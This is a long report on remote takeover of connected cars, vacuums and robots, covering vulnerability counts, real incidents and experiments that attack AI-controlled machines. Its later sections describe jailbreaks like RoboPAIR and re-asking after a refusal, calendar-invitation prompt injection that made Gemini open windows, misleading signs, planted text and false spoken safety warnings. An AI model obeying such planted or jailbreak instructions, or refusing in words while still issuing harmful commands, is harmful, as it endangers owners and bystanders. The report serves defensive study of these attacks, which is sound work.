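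The drone maker DJI had a similar fault in its Romo robot vacuum. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his Romo communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a game controller. According to Fortune (2026), the servers accepted his vacuum's token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, which let him see through their cameras and listen through their microphones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that DJI fixed the flaw after learning of it. Azdoufal was not looking for a vulnerability, so other owners with AI assistants seem likely to find similar ones.

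SharkNinja, the maker of Shark vacuums, acknowledged tokay0's report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on July 13. The company repaired its cloud service a week later, and owners did not have to install anything. The quick repair after publication suggests that the delay was not mainly technical, though a company may need time to check that tighter permissions won't disconnect customers' machines.

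### The cases compared

The table applies the same five questions to each robot.

| Robot | How the attacker reached it | Which check was missing | What the intruder could do | Which limit still held | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, 2025 | Bluetooth | A separate key for each robot, and a check on setup messages | Control the robot's computer | None reported | Separate keys by 2026 |
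| Unitree Go2, 2025–26 | The robot's network or altered data in the phone app | Who had sent or changed a program | Run any program | None reported | New firmware; one flaw likely to stay in the education version |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | Bluetooth and a free account | Whether the account owned the robot | Control the movement computer | None reported | Cloud check in July; firmware in September, unchecked by Laflamme |
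| Vision 60, 2026 | The robot's Wi-Fi or local network | Login and proof of who was in control | Steer the robot and lock out its operator | An unnoticed second controller had only partial control | None reported |
| Shark vacuum, 2026 | The internet, with another vacuum's certificate | Whether the certificate belonged to the vacuum receiving the command | Steer the vacuum; see video and maps | None reported | Cloud repair on July 20 |

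Researchers picked these machines, and a public database of robot flaws launched in December 2026 covers many more.

The column on limits is nearly empty, partly because most of the researchers stopped once they controlled the robot's computer. They had little reason to find out whether a motor would carry out a dangerous movement, and a test with a 41-kilogram humanoid could have hurt someone. The published work therefore explains fairly clearly how intruders get into robots, but it contains little about what would limit the harm afterwards.

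The design of the robots may also be part of the reason. The Jeep's brakes had their own control unit, which rejected certain commands at speed even after the attackers had taken over the dashboard computer. Laflamme's warning about collision detection suggests that on the G1, an intruder could switch off the safety checks from the computer that moves the legs. Such checks can prevent accidents but offer little protection against someone who controls that computer. Speed or force limits built into the motor controllers would be harder to remove, if that computer could not rewrite their firmware.

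## What vulnerability databases and real incidents show

Published demonstrations can't show where flaws are most common or how often people misuse them. Studies that count hundreds of flaws give better evidence of where they are most common, and records of real misuse give some evidence of how often it happens.

### What contestants found in 48 cars

Most of the 649 flaws that Wang and colleagues collected came from eight contests in China between January 2023 and April 2024. Each contest lasted about 15 days and covered six cars. The teams, mostly from security companies and universities, had a car and its app but no technical documentation. They submitted 751 reports, and other researchers sent 139 more through a website. Experts checked the reports on real cars and discarded 241 that they could not reproduce or that were duplicates or outside the study's scope.

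The experts then placed 321 of the flaws (49.5%) outside the vehicle, with 245 in cloud platforms, 66 in phone apps and 10 in charging stations. Another 297 were inside the vehicle, including 208 in the entertainment system, and 31 were in networks such as the CAN bus.

Judging by these numbers, the server flaws at Kia and Subaru do not seem unusual. Many of the flaws were also elementary. The experts counted 75 weak passwords, and some cars still had publicly known software flaws for which fixes had existed since 2017.

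But the count partly reflects what a team can find in 15 days. Contestants found nearly all the cloud flaws by probing a service from outside, which requires no hardware. For most of the flaws in entertainment systems, they had to extract and analyse the firmware. The experts placed only 46 flaws in the group that includes driver-assistance computers, gateways and simpler control units. Those parts may be safer or may just take longer to examine.

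Comparisons between types of car are even weaker. Cars with partial automation averaged 11.6 flaws, while cars one level of automation higher averaged 5.3, but the study had only six cars at the higher level. More than half of the 48 cars were made in China, and confidentiality agreements prevent Wang and colleagues from naming the models. They warn that their results may not apply to other cars or to attackers with more time.

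### Why other studies give different shares

In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched the US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalogue of reported software flaws, for words connected with cars. They removed false matches by hand, such as a record that used "vehicle" to mean a method of attack. This left 1,663 records from 2018 to September 2024.

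About 61% of these records concerned chips and their embedded software. Only 14% concerned external applications, which can include software for parking, car rental, dealers and insurers.

A newer study by Basu and other researchers in Sweden found nearly the opposite. External applications were the largest group, at 36.2% of 413 records, and chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). The study also used the US database, but its records began in January 2022.

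The starting date explains most of the difference. In the older study, chips made up about 80% of the records from 2018 to 2021. Chip records peaked at 334 in 2019, when the database received many reports about Qualcomm chips, and fell to one in the first nine months of 2024. Among the older study's records from 2022 onwards, external applications make up 32% and chips 22%, close to the newer result. The remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers filtered the records, since the older study kept about 530 for that period.

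| Study | What it counted | External software | Chips and embedded software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Staron, all years | 1,663 public records, 2018 to September 2024 | 14% | 61% |
| Basu and Staron, later years only | About 530 public records, 2022 to September 2024 | 32% | 22% |
| Newer Swedish study, reported by Öz | 413 public records, 2022 to September 2024 | 36.2% | 23.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 649 flaws confirmed on real cars | 49.5% | No separate category |

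The near disappearance of chip records is harder to explain. Chips may have become safer, but the search found only records whose text contained a car-related word. If a large chip maker stopped mentioning cars in its descriptions, the search would miss the flaws in its chips even though cars still had them.

However, the search method probably does not fully explain the rise of external software. The newer study also applied the method of earlier research, which covered 2010 to 2019, to its own records and again found a larger share of external software.

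Wang and colleagues found a still higher share, partly because their study defined "outside the vehicle" differently. Their definition included the cloud platforms, apps and charging stations that work with a car, but not, for example, a car-rental company's booking software. Their contestants could also test servers directly, while a public database contains only reported flaws. A carmaker that fixes its own server has little reason to publish a record, because its customers have nothing to install. Public databases therefore probably undercount server flaws like the one that exposed millions of Kias.

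The newer Swedish study also scanned 20 open-source projects that developers use in cars or to build car software. It identified 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made components that many programs can share. This count may overstate the danger, because a project may include a library without ever using the faulty part. Srijita Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean that every flaw is open to remote attack or gives access to driving controls. The findings also cannot show what share of cars an attacker could hack.

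### What a severity score leaves out

Most public vulnerability records include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly an attack would affect the system's data and operation, but not whether the system controls a motor.

In Basu and Staron's study, the average severity score was "high" every year, ranging from 7.19 to 8.08. But this average is a poor guide to danger on the road because it covers very different faults, including one in a Chevrolet's entertainment system that let a specially made music file temporarily stop the media player.

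Wang and colleagues used their own ratings, which combined the ease of an attack with its impact. They also recorded each flaw's possible consequences, and a single flaw could have several. They judged that 84% of the flaws could expose private data, 38% could let an attacker take control, and 27% could help someone hold a company's systems or data to ransom. About 2% could let a thief unlock a car, and ten flaws (1.5%) could cause a driving accident.

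For the 38%, the study defines taking control as control of critical functions such as steering or braking, but most of those flaws were in the entertainment system. An attacker who takes over that system may still have to get past a gateway or a separate chip to reach the brakes, as in the Tesla and the Jeep. The study does not report how many contestants did so.

None of the ten flaws that could cause an accident was rated above "medium". Five of them, which involved feeding the car a false GPS position, were rated "low". The experts rated nine other flaws "critical", mainly because each affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles.

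This is a reasonable way for a company to decide what to fix first, since a flaw in 300,000 cars needs attention even if it only unlocks doors. But someone who counts the critical flaws to estimate how many people could be hurt would miss all ten. The severity ratings in the FDA's medical device notices are an equally poor guide to injuries.

A better sign of danger is whether attackers have used a flaw. Öz reports that only 17 car-related flaws from the newer study's period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws with known attacks. The catalogue is incomplete, because a flaw is added only after someone notices and reports an attack.

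### Records of flaws in robots

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group assessed 1,134 records and found that an attacker could use 897 of the flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth, while only eight required touching the hardware.

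Only 255 of the records were specific to robots, so the four-in-five figure is not the share of robot flaws that allow such attacks. By the group's count, an attacker could use 167 of those 255 flaws (65.5%) over a network without logging in and without the owner doing anything.

The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255 robot flaws, about half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Part of this gap may exist because fixes to AI software are easier to see. Its developers often work in public, so anyone can check whether they have fixed a flaw. A robot maker may send new firmware to customers without announcing it, as Ghost Robotics may have done.

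On the other hand, owners do not always install available fixes. Two years after Abbott began updating its heart implants, only about a quarter of the active devices had the new firmware. The share of robots with unrepaired flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the database suggests.

The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could have serious physical effects. This is about 20 times the share of car flaws that Wang and colleagues linked to accidents, but the two shares are hard to compare because most of what a robot does is move, while much of a car's software has nothing to do with driving. Each team also relied on its own judgement, and the robot group stresses that its number does not describe proven attacks.

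The security company VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers organize the Robotic Hacking Village, an event for people who want to learn to attack robots. VicOne sells security services to robot makers and operators, according to The Robot Report, so it has an interest in people taking these flaws seriously. The records describe publicly disclosed flaws that others can check, so that interest is not a reason to dismiss them. The 81 call for more caution because they depend more on opinion.

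Every count of published flaws depends partly on how closely researchers have looked. Unitree has many partly because researchers have examined its robots so closely. A rival with none may have better security, or nobody may have looked. A company that opens a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, as Unitree did, may also seem to get worse while its products are improving. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor basis for deciding which robot to buy or connect to an AI agent, and how quickly a maker fixes reported flaws is a more useful measure.

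### Cars and vacuums that outsiders took over

In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept honking. They had bought the cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that fitted some of its cars with a device it could control through a website. If a customer fell behind on payments, the dealership could disable the car instead of sending someone to repossess it.

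*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had lost his job at the dealership and charged him with breach of computer security. The details come from police and remain allegations. The dealership had closed the man's account, but he allegedly logged in with a former colleague's password. According to a Wired report quoted by Schneier in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically.

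*Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (The Register, 2010) reports that people first blamed a system failure and that the trouble stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords. Some owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay. The reports do not describe anyone losing power while driving, which fits a device that acted on the starter and the horn.

The intruder needed no technical skill. The website checked that the password was valid, but that did not prove who was using it. It also did not limit how many cars one account could disable. A dealership rarely needs to disable dozens of cars in a short time, so a limit would have interfered very little with its work. A limit would matter more if an AI agent held the account, because an agent could get through all 1,100 names before anyone answered the first complaint.

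In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in the United States. In Los Angeles, one of them used a vacuum to chase its owner's dog while shouting abuse through the speaker, according to ABC News, the Australian broadcaster that investigated the cases. On the same day, someone hijacked another family's vacuum, and the father put it in the garage and never switched it on again. Five days later, racial slurs came from a vacuum in El Paso until its owners unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* notes that it is unclear how many vacuums were affected in total.

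Ecovacs said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaking into its systems. In a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, the company blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try names and passwords stolen from other websites. But security researchers had already told Ecovacs about significant flaws in its robots and app, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). ABC had also taken control of a nearby vacuum over Bluetooth.

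The company's explanation is plausible for these cases. Someone using Bluetooth would have had to be near each home, and Los Angeles and El Paso are hundreds of miles apart. But a flaw in the online service could have produced the same result, and nothing published shows which happened.

The possible causes need different fixes. A second login step, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would stop most attacks that rely on reused passwords, but it would not help against flaws in the robots themselves. Some of those flaws could give an attacker complete control from Bluetooth range or with suitable network access, according to an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, which lists firmware fixes. The affected models include the GOAT G1, a robotic lawnmower, which could do more harm than a vacuum.

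In both Austin and the Ecovacs cases, the victims noticed the intrusion because the intruder made noise. Someone who quietly watched through a vacuum's camera might never have appeared in a news report. The public record of real incidents therefore probably understates how common spying is relative to pranks.

### A stop signal and a faulty update

Polish trains can receive a radio signal that makes them brake at once. In August 2023, people without authorization broadcast this signal near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains. According to Wired, they also played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Officials said passengers had not been in danger, and trains were running again within hours.

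The signal had no authentication, so a train would respond to a prank as it would to a railway worker's warning. As with heart implants, open access had a safety benefit, because a lost key or failed login could keep staff from stopping a train in time.

An unauthenticated stop signal is much safer than an unauthenticated signal to accelerate, but it still lets an outsider disrupt a whole region. If every robot in a warehouse obeyed such a radio signal, an outsider could stop them all at once, whereas pressing a stop button on a robot's body halts only that robot.

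In October 2025, the carmaker Stellantis sent a faulty over-the-air update to some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids. Owners reported that their cars lost drive power while moving, in some cases at highway speed. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a corrected one.

Miller and Valasek had produced a similar effect on one Jeep in 2015, but this time there was no attacker. Code signing would not have prevented the failure, because the software came from the manufacturer and a signature shows only who approved an update, not whether it works.

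A manufacturer can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small number of machines first, as Kramer and Fu recommended for pacemakers. It can also have each machine keep its previous software so that the update can be reversed. Both precautions would help when an AI agent controls the machine, since a new version of the AI model may behave differently even if the machine's firmware hasn't changed.

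### The record of injuries

These studies and incidents include no confirmed injury from a malicious remote takeover of a car, a medical device or a firearm. The evidence is best for medical devices, because the FDA collects reports of harm and publishes what it knows. The evidence on cars is mostly statements from companies such as Fiat Chrysler about their own products, and there is little evidence on firearms.

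Injuries from such hacks are probably very rare. A method that worked well would probably have spread, and repeated crashes with no obvious cause would have been harder to overlook. Some injuries could still have gone unrecognized, since an attack like the one on the Jeep leaves almost no trace.

The result also depends on which machines are included. In January 2008, a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, used a modified remote control to switch tram tracks. Trams derailed, injuring 12 people, according to news reports at the time. Like many of the cars and robots, the track switches acted on a signal without checking who had sent it.

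Sceptics can make a strong case that theft and data loss are the usual harms. Most attackers want money, and a stolen car or a list of customers is worth more to them than a crash. In Wang and colleagues' study, far more flaws could expose data than cause an accident. The flaws at Kia and in the KARR alarms would be most useful to thieves and stalkers.

That argument is convincing about the past but less reliable as a forecast, partly because money can also be a motive for physical disruption. The Austin intruder apparently wanted revenge, but a criminal with the same access could have demanded payment to let 1,100 people drive to work. The opportunities are also changing. In 2010, the dealership's website could disable starters and sound horns. An account that lets an AI agent control delivery robots or forklifts can move heavy objects near people, so a stolen password for it would be more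 dangerous.

The sceptics' argument also has limited bearing on which safeguards are worth building. Ordinary faults already injure people, as faults in Tandem's insulin pumps did, and an AI agent can send a dangerous command by mistake. A limit on speed or force built into a motor controller can help in those cases as well as during an attack, so it is useful however common malicious takeovers turn out to be.

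## Experiments that give false instructions to AI-driven machines

The intruders in the earlier cases mostly bypassed whatever was supposed to control the machine. Other researchers have tried to mislead the AI model that commands a machine, without tampering with the machine's software. In some of these experiments, the attacker only had to send a calendar invitation or put up a sign.

Some experiments test whether a model refuses a harmful request from its own user (jailbreaking). Others test whether someone else's text can redirect the model during a harmless task (prompt injection). Only prompt injection amounts to remote override, because a jailbreak leaves the user in charge.

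### Harmful requests from the user

In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that uses one AI model to write requests to a target model and revise them until the target complies. Older jailbreak methods often failed on robots because the target model produced commands that the robot could not run, so RoboPAIR also checks that the robot can run them.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes tests on three systems: a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that used GPT-4o, and Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia. Dolphins wasn't connected to a car and only wrote driving plans for short videos. The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each one five times.

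The systems complied with direct requests in 9 of 105 trials and with RoboPAIR's requests in all 105. For the Go2, a trial counted as compliance only if the robot physically carried out the action. In a much simpler method, the researchers responded to a refusal by asking again without the details that made the request sound dangerous, and the systems complied in 101 of 105 trials. The refused request was still in the model's context, so the model had the information it needed to recognize that the second was dangerous too. It would not have had that information if an attacker had begun with the harmless-sounding version.

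Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the researchers told the manufacturers before publishing. None of the three companies answered Choi's request for comment.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, but newer models have a similar weakness. In October 2026, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* reported tests of models including GPT-6 Sol. The models refused 73% of openly harmful requests in ordinary text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a robot, depending on the method of control.

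The researchers repeated the test on a physical robot with six of the models. These models refused 18% of requests in 612 trials, compared with 72% in text. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none in 201 trials on the robot, though they had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests.

When the models read a list of the objects present and answered in text, they refused 172 of 210 requests involving a burner, a toaster or a brick. When they had the same list but controlled a simulated robot, they refused none, so missing information does not explain the difference. The models did not become more compliant about everything. Two Claude models agreed to every ordinary text request involving a doll, but in tests with the real robot, requests involving the doll drew more refusals than those involving any other object.

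These figures are refusal rates, so the robot did not necessarily do damage whenever the model failed to refuse. But they show that a model's behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to how it behaves when controlling a machine. Huang and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a model refuses in words but still produces the harmful commands, so a safety test that checks only the verbal reply would count it as a success.

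### A calendar invitation that opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) got Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a real home by sending a calendar invitation that contained instructions for it. The recipient asked only about upcoming meetings, but Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. At the time, the assistant ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro.

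The researchers attacked only their own accounts and recorded 14 kinds of attack on video. Most of these attacks had no physical effect. The videos prove that the attacks worked, but not how often they would work. A comparison condition matters less here than in the other experiments, because an assistant does not normally open a window when someone asks about meetings.

Google had tried to keep the assistant's functions apart by using separate agents for the calendar and the home devices. Each agent had its own private context, and only a central model could start another agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the planted instructions, to the central model. Something similar happened in the sedan that Checkoway and colleagues attacked in 2011, where the few units that connected the separate CAN buses let an intruder cross from one bus to another.

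As with other indirect injections, authentication at the window would not have helped. The missing check was whether the owner wanted the window open.

An attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar settings determined whether an invitation appeared automatically. A setting that admits only known senders would stop most strangers, but not a former partner or a colleague. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change the default.

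The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although one of the attacks had opened a window.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings come from a scoring method adapted from the car industry, so they are weaker evidence than repeating the attacks would be.

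The confirmations are probably Google's most useful change for protecting physical devices, because they can work even when the model fails to detect an attack. They resemble the button that researchers recommended for the KARR car alarm. A confirmation helps only if it shows the real action and the user reads it, and people who confirm dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading.

Nassi and colleagues hoped that their study would change attitudes to AI assistants as the 2015 Jeep attack had changed attitudes to connected cars.

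### Signs that cars and drones can read

An attacker may not need an account or a network address to give false instructions to a machine that can read signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs in front of cameras that sent images to GPT-4o or to InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They used simulated scenes for two drone tasks and photographs of real streets for a driving task. They also tested printed signs on a small robotic car in a university building.

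An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows of the table cover images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
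| Car decides how to proceed | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic car faces an obstacle | 4% | 88% or 93%, depending on where the sign was | 17% | 54% or 42% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's preferred driving answer a third of the time, which makes it too unreliable to drive a car even when nobody is attacking it. Adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points.

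The study used just over a hundred images. The percentages for the robotic car seem to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. However, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* says that the printed signs also overrode the car's navigation. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

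GPT-4o described the vehicle in front of the robotic car and noted that moving forward could cause a crash, yet it told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. False signs can mislead people too, but most drivers would not follow one into an obstacle they could see.

Plain signs often failed, so the researchers used a program to search for wording and colours that worked. The search required many trial runs on the same model, but the signs it found also worked in scenes the researchers had not prepared for.

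Burbano and colleagues explain why authentication is hard to apply here. A smart speaker could accept commands only from members of a household, but a car on a public street must respond to temporary signs and to road workers it has never encountered. Ignoring all text would stop the attack but make the car worse at driving. They conclude that the machine must decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation. The robotic car could have made part of that decision with a distance sensor and a simple brake, without reading any text.

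### Planted text, speech and distance readings

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested attacks through several senses of a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to one zone, and an attack through text or speech succeeded if the robot drove to another. Dorzhiev ran three kinds of planted text 100 times each on five models. Without an attack, all five models chose the correct zone every time.

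Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n went to the wrong zone in every attack run. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always resisted text that openly contradicted their orders, but always followed text that imitated the system's formatting. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the three kinds of text in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. A larger model is therefore not necessarily safer, but five models from different families are too few to show how size affects resistance.

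Small samples can mislead. The attack on DeepSeek had seemed to work every time in five runs, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because 15 of the 100 runs timed out and Dorzhiev counted them as failures. Repeating one text 100 times measures only how consistently a model responds to that text, and gives little information about other wordings an attacker could try.

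In the camera test, text-recognition software preserved the planted instructions from all five generated images. In the microphone test, Dorzhiev used synthetic speech and tested only DeepSeek, which went to the wrong zone in 89 of 90 runs. Speech recognition badly garbled one of the three instructions, but that instruction still worked in 29 of 30 runs.

The last test used fake distance-sensor readings. DeepSeek turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs, but this is less informative about AI models than the other results. A conventional program would also stop if its sensor reported obstacles on every side. To send the readings, an attacker would need access to the robot's internal network, and anyone with that access could command the motors directly, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. Like a car's CAN bus, the network did not authenticate messages, though the robot's communication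 software can do so if its owner turns that feature on.

Dorzhiev tested the false readings because they are harder to notice than false motor commands. The robot's records would show it stopping for an obstacle, which is what it should do. The TrackingPoint rifle had the same problem when its scope calculated a shot from a false setting.

Dorzhiev also tried a filter that screened incoming text. It blocked the original attacks, but 2 of 19 reworded versions got through in nearly every trial. The filter did not inspect the distance readings.

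### A stop command that anyone can give

The model's caution can also be a weakness. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested whether short, false safety warnings could stop a home robot. They gave an AI model a realistic image of a room, a household task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech with the warnings added. The model then chose from 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person, but no robot carried them out.

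The experiment tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B, with 20 repetitions for single warnings and 10 for combinations. Without a false warning, the models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. With standing instructions that treated the audio as trustworthy, the five most effective warnings stopped them in 45% to 84% of trials. The average across all 15 warnings was between 10% and 40%, depending on the model.

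Steinberg and Gal then tried six written defences, which they added to the robot's standing instructions. The table gives the average for the four models with the five most effective warnings.

| What the instructions told the model to do | Trials in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| Trust the audio (no defence) | 68% |
| Accept warnings only from a registered voice | 58% |
| Compare each warning with the camera image | 31% |
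| Slow down and ask a person instead of stopping | 24% |
| Work through a list of checks before stopping | 22% |
| Ignore warnings in the audio | 12% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9% |

The rule about registered voices did little because the model received only a transcript and could not check the speaker's voice. A model can follow an authentication rule in its instructions only if it also has a way to authenticate people.

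The instruction to ignore audio warnings was much more effective, but with it, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal report that every defence that reduced false stops also made the models respond less to real danger. This is partly because a true warning and a false one can consist of the same words, so a model that has only the words cannot tell them apart.

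Other information can help a model reject a false warning. A warning about a spill, which the camera could contradict, stopped the models in 2% of trials, while a warning about a fault inside the motor stopped them in 11%. The models had no access to the motor's temperature, but a program connected to a temperature sensor could have checked the claim.

A machine that waits for several warnings before stopping can still be fooled. Two different false warnings generally caused more stops than the same one given twice. Qwen stopped in 90% of cases with two different warnings, compared with 46% when one was repeated. The models seemed to treat the two warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, although both could have come from one loudspeaker.

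Counting only complete stops also understates the disruption. When Qwen had instructions to ignore the audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Qwen often paused like this even when there was no warning, so the attack did not cause all of these pauses. Steinberg and Gal estimate that the attack added about 32 percentage points to the disruption.

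In Qwen at least, the false stops seem to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. A version of the model without that training stopped about as often, in 14.5% of trials compared with 13.8% for the version with it.

If anyone can trigger a machine's stop command, an outsider can use it to override the machine remotely, as happened with the Polish trains. Stopping is usually safe, but a robot that stops while helping someone stand up could injure them. People also learn to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones, as with the intrusion alarm in the GAO audit that was always red.

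If every stop required a password, bystanders could not stop a robot in an emergency. A stop button on the robot's body avoids this problem, and its signal does not have to pass through an AI model. A speech-recognition service shared by many robots is a greater risk, because an intruder who broke into it might stop them all. Steinberg and Gal raised this possibility but did not test it. They recommended checking voices before the audio becomes text and using interlocks outside the model, which they also left for later research.

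### How far the comparison with device hacking goes

The machines in these experiments share the most common fault in the older cases, which is that they accept a command without proof that the sender is authorised to give it. Gemini opened a window on instructions from whoever had written the invitation, much as the Go2 ran programs from anyone on its internal network. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analysed the design of a robot that uses a cloud-based AI model and found a similar gap, in that nothing between the user's input and the motors independently checked what a command meant.

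On a CAN bus, a speed reading and a brake command have separate formats, so a carmaker can require a signature on the brake command and treat the reading as data. A language model has no fixed boundary between commands and information, and training can only make it more likely to treat an order, a meeting title or the words on a sign correctly.

Digital signatures therefore solve less of the problem. If a robot's camera digitally signs its images, the robot can verify that a picture came from that camera, but not that the person who put up a sign in the picture has the right to give it orders.

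This kind of flaw is also harder to fix than the Jeep's. Fiat Chrysler could close the connection that let strangers into the Jeep because drivers did not need it, but Google can't stop Gemini from reading calendars without removing a feature people want. The confirmations instead limit what Gemini does after reading them.

In other ways, prompt injection is less useful to an attacker than the older methods. Altered firmware stays in place and can control everything the computer controls, while planted text works only some of the time and only through the tools the model already has. Its effects usually end with the conversation, although Nassi and colleagues warn that a false entry in an assistant's saved memory could last much longer.

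Planted instructions may also spread. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested a robotic system run by several AI agents and found that an attack on one could reach others through shared parts of their prompts. The agents pass on the attack as text, much as the infected diagnostic tool could pass malicious software from car to car.

Steinberg and Gal concede that someone close enough to play a false warning could also unplug the robot or block its path. That is a reasonable objection to the local attacks, but not to the calendar invitation, which an attacker could send from anywhere.

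It is safest for designers to assume that an attacker may control the model's output completely, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026) argues for planning on that basis. A designer who instead assumes that the model usually resists attacks would need to know how often it fails, and the existing experiments can't provide that number for current machines.

### What is still untested in late 2026

The experiments with the newest models and those with hidden instructions hardly overlap.

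| Experiment | Models | What physically operated |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Dolphins | The Go2 robot dog; Dolphins only wrote plans |
| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini assistant of early 2025 | Windows, a boiler and lights |
| Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | A small robotic car, in one of the tests |
| Dorzhiev | Five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash | Nothing |
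| Steinberg and Gal | Four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano | Nothing |
| *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* | Models including GPT-6 Sol | A robot, in 612 trials |

GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in the table, rarely refused openly harmful requests from its user when it controlled a robot. The test did not measure whether a stranger's sign or invitation would redirect it. *RoboJailBench* (2026) also covers fairly recent models, including GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

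Newer models may resist hidden instructions better. Companies know about prompt injection, so their products may have filters that the experiments left out, as Dorzhiev notes about the simulated robot. But a more capable model can also be easier to attack. In new scenes, the signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5, and Burbano and colleagues think this was because GPT-4o read them better.

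Simulations can be informative about a model's decisions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, the six models refused 19% of requests with a simulated robot and 18% with the real one. The results may not match as closely for hidden instructions, which depend on whether a real camera can read a sign or a microphone can pick up a voice. A simulation also can't show whether a real robot's bumper would have stopped it before it hit anything.

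In at least one recent physical demonstration, presenters at the Black Hat conference in August turned a Unitree Go2 robot dog on a person by talking to it, according to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). A single demonstration can't provide a success rate. To measure one, researchers would need to repeat hidden-instruction attacks many times on a current model that controls a real machine, with the product's usual filters and interlocks switched on, and record which of these safeguards stopped attacks.

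## Tampered models, add-ons and tool servers

Altered software, such as the unsigned firmware in the Jeep, stays in place, unlike a misleading sign or calendar entry. Like a car, an agent receives new software after installation, so attackers can compromise its update channel. It may be more exposed than a car because it can combine a model from one company with add-ons and tools from a dozen other publishers.

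### What an agent receives after installation

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An owner can download the weights or use a model that runs on a provider's server. A fine-tuned add-on is a much smaller set of numbers that adapts a general model to one job, such as driving a particular robot. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. Stored instructions are standing text that describes the model's job.

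| What the agent receives | Who can change it | What the machine can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a provider's server | The provider | That it is connected to the right provider |
| Downloaded model weights | The publisher, or an intruder on the download site | That the file matches the publisher's signature, if there is one |
| Fine-tuned add-on | Whoever trains it or supplies the training examples | The same, but not what the examples contained |
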